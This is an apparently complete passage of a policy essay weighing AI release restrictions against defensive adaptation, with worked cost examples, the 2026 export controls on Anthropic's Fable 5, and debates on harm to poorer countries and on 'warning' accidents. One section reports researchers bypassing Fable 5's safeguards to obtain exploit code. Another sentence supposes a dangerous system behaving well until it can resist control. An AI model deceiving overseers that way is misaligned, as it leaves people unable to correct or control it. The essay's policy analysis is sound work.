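If defenders do nothing until the attacks begin, restriction only postpones the harm, and society loses the benefits of AI in the meantime. If they start adapting immediately, each month of delay up to the twelfth prevents enough harm to outweigh the benefits lost. Restriction is then worthwhile because it gives defenders time to finish adapting, so the two policies do not compete.

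Restriction and adaptation do compete once the defences are ready. When repairs take 4 months instead of 12, the best delay falls to 4 months, so a government can sensibly relax its restrictions sooner because defences have improved. Relaxing them when it announces the repairs, before defenders have completed them, would be a mistake. In the second row, lifting the restriction on the first day raises the total cost from 36 to 120.

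In this example, an advocate of permanent restriction needs to believe that no repair is possible and that governments can enforce the restriction while keeping the harm it causes to 3 units a month. Permanent restriction would then be best, because attackers would otherwise go on doing 10 units of harm every month. These conditions are more plausible for engineered pathogens than for hacking, because defenders can fix software much faster than they can develop and distribute a vaccine. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that the monthly harm from restriction would not stay at 3 units, since enforcement becomes more intrusive as the technology gets cheaper.

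### Whether anyone uses the time

Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos as a kind of adaptation buffer with drawbacks. The public waits longer for useful products, and outsiders find it harder to check a company's claims about a model they cannot use.

Defenders have not used the time well so far. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* concludes that Mythos and other new models sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, notes that many systems stay unpatched for months or years. This fits the slow repairs Anthropic reported in May. Such a buffer lies somewhere between the first two rows of the table. More money for repairs would make each month of delay more valuable.

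The buffer can also shrink while defenders are working. Just Security, another legal publication, reports that at least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors, and that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, partly by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that the White House alleged in July that Moonshot had built its open-weight model Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. If the allegation is true, letting the public use a model through a company's servers helps competitors publish something similar, so limiting access could give defenders more time than the past gap between American and Chinese models suggests. Stout instead concludes that companies should do more to detect distillation by their customers and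 that governments should leave open models alone.

Kapoor and Narayanan also suggest why governments neglect adaptation. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which the US federal government is not very good at. Restricting an AI company can take a single order from the executive, and it is satisfying because it puts the burden on those who created the risk. Restriction might therefore crowd out adaptation by letting a government feel that it has dealt with the problem. If a cheaper training method then defeated the restriction, the damage would be greater because nobody had prepared. They present this as a suspicion, but it is at least as plausible as the critic's worry that adaptation crowds out restriction.

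### The June 2026 export controls

A test of these ideas came on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to selected defenders. The US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

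Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of what prompted the order. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the danger was small, and the government has not published its own evidence. But if these results are right, the order did not keep this particular ability from anyone.

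The order did keep the models from defenders. Turner reports in *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders* that more than 50 security professionals asked the government to lift the controls for this reason. An adaptation buffer is supposed to give defenders a capability before attackers have it, but this order initially took it from both. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to about 100 approved American organisations, according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026). Selected defenders then had Mythos 5, the stronger model, for a few days while the public still had no access to either model.

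The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also refused more harmless requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the controls.

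The government relaxed its restrictions because of changes to the model's safeguards and promises from its developer, not because of how well hospitals, banks or software maintainers could now defend themselves. The companies had made their own release decisions on much the same basis. Two months of organised defensive work under Project Glasswing had not stopped the government from imposing the controls in the first place. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had just limited its GPT-5.6 model to approved customers at the government's request. Adaptation and restriction were therefore increasing together in mid-2026.

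This is only weak evidence against political substitution. Both policies were probably responses to the same jump in hacking ability, which could hide a smaller effect of one on the other. The official reasons may also be incomplete, since customers and security experts were pressing the government to restore access. The episode also lasted only 18 days, too short for defences to improve enough to influence the decision.

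The episode is better evidence about how governments restrict AI. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Axios describes the existing arrangements as ad hoc. A hospital or software company cannot plan its repairs around a delay that begins without warning and may end any day. A delay helps adaptation only if defenders know roughly how long they have and keep their own access while it lasts.

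### Countries that cannot protect themselves

Political substitution is most dangerous when the government that decides on restriction does not answer to the people who would be harmed. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China. If a country that hosts such companies protects its own hospitals and banks, it has less to fear from the release of a dangerous model, but a country with old computers and few security staff is as exposed as before. Climate policy has the same problem, because a rich country that has built sea walls has less reason to cut emissions that will flood a poorer one.

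Suppose releasing a hacking model without restrictions would do 50 units of damage in the host country and 200 in poorer countries, and restricting it would leave the host 30 units worse off. The host restricts the model, because 50 is more than 30. It then improves its defences until release would do only 20 units of damage there. Lifting the restriction now leaves the host 10 units better off, but the poorer countries suffer the full 200.

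This is closer to true moral hazard than anything in the geoengineering debate. The host's share of the harm, λ, has dropped from a fifth to an eleventh, so the host takes more risk. This can happen without callousness or error if its voters judge their own safety correctly but don't consider anyone else's.

Sharing defences would reduce the damage but might not change the decision. If the host helped the poorer countries cut their losses from 200 to 80, it would still lift the restriction. Total damage would fall from 220 to 100, which is still more than the 30 lost by keeping the restriction. The host would need to count foreign losses when deciding, for example under a treaty that required it to consult other countries or compensate them.

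This problem is probably worst for fraud and for attacks on local hospitals, power grids and government offices, because staff training, backups and spare equipment protect only the places that have them. Some of the host's spending on software security also helps other countries, since a browser update protects anyone who installs it, wherever they live. A contagious pathogen would cross borders, so a rich country has a selfish reason to keep restricting AI that could help someone make one.

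Restriction can also leave other countries exposed. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, in June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off the models a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to have its own AI. A European hospital may run the same flawed software as an American one, but its defenders had to wait longer for the best tool for finding the flaws. A country that depends on foreign AI can therefore suffer if the host country restricts it too little or restricts it without regard to foreign defenders.

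### Losing the warnings

Another argument against adaptation is that it might work too well. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that preventing AI accidents could increase the risk of human extinction. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, set out their reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Humanity may need a ban on advanced AI research in order to survive.
2. People are unlikely to support such a ban until they see AI do serious harm.
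3. Preventing accidents removes the harm that would have warned them.
4. So preventing accidents may make a catastrophe more likely.

The argument concerns safety work in general, but it applies just as well to adaptation. If good defences stop every small AI-enabled attack, the public may conclude that AI is safe. Cappelen and colleagues suggest it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

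The argument cannot be dismissed just because accidents kill people. Suppose a disaster that killed 1,000 people would raise the chance of a ban by 5 percentage points, and a ban would lower the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, the disaster would save 4 million lives in expectation. If these estimates were right, the expected benefit would outweigh the deaths on numbers alone.

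But these estimates are guesses, and even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that people who profit from AI could present a small accident as a fault that engineers can fix. A very large one might come too late to help. To be a useful warning, an accident has to be frightening enough to change policy without doing irreparable damage, and nobody can ensure that accidents will be that size. There may also be no warning at all, if a dangerous system behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist control. A disaster could even lead governments to race for stronger AI in the name of defence, in which case the 1,000 deaths would have made the danger worse.

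Sterri and Skjelbred also doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely in pursuit of a distant goal that may be neither achievable nor necessary. The objection is especially strong for AI because so many of the victims would be third parties who never agreed to serve as a warning, such as patients who die when criminals shut down a hospital. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also have little credibility when they tried to use it to argue for restrictions. Sterri and Skjelbred instead propose harnessing anger over jobs lost to AI, though they concede that this too is ethically dubious and may require letting people come to harm.

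Letting harm happen is also a poor way to warn people, because governments can learn from failed attacks and from tests that hurt nobody. The government imposed the June export controls, one of its most drastic restrictions on AI, because of a laboratory demonstration with no known victims. This shows that officials sometimes act before a disaster, although the controls lasted less than three weeks and a single demonstration might not sustain support for a permanent ban.

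The argument is right that quiet adaptation can hide the threat from the public. If a bank blocks 10,000 cloned-voice calls and tells nobody, voters and legislators can't know how hard criminals are trying. Defenders could fix this by publishing the number of attacks they stop as well as the number that succeed, and by reporting near misses to a public body, as airlines do. The public would then still be warned without anyone having to lose their savings.
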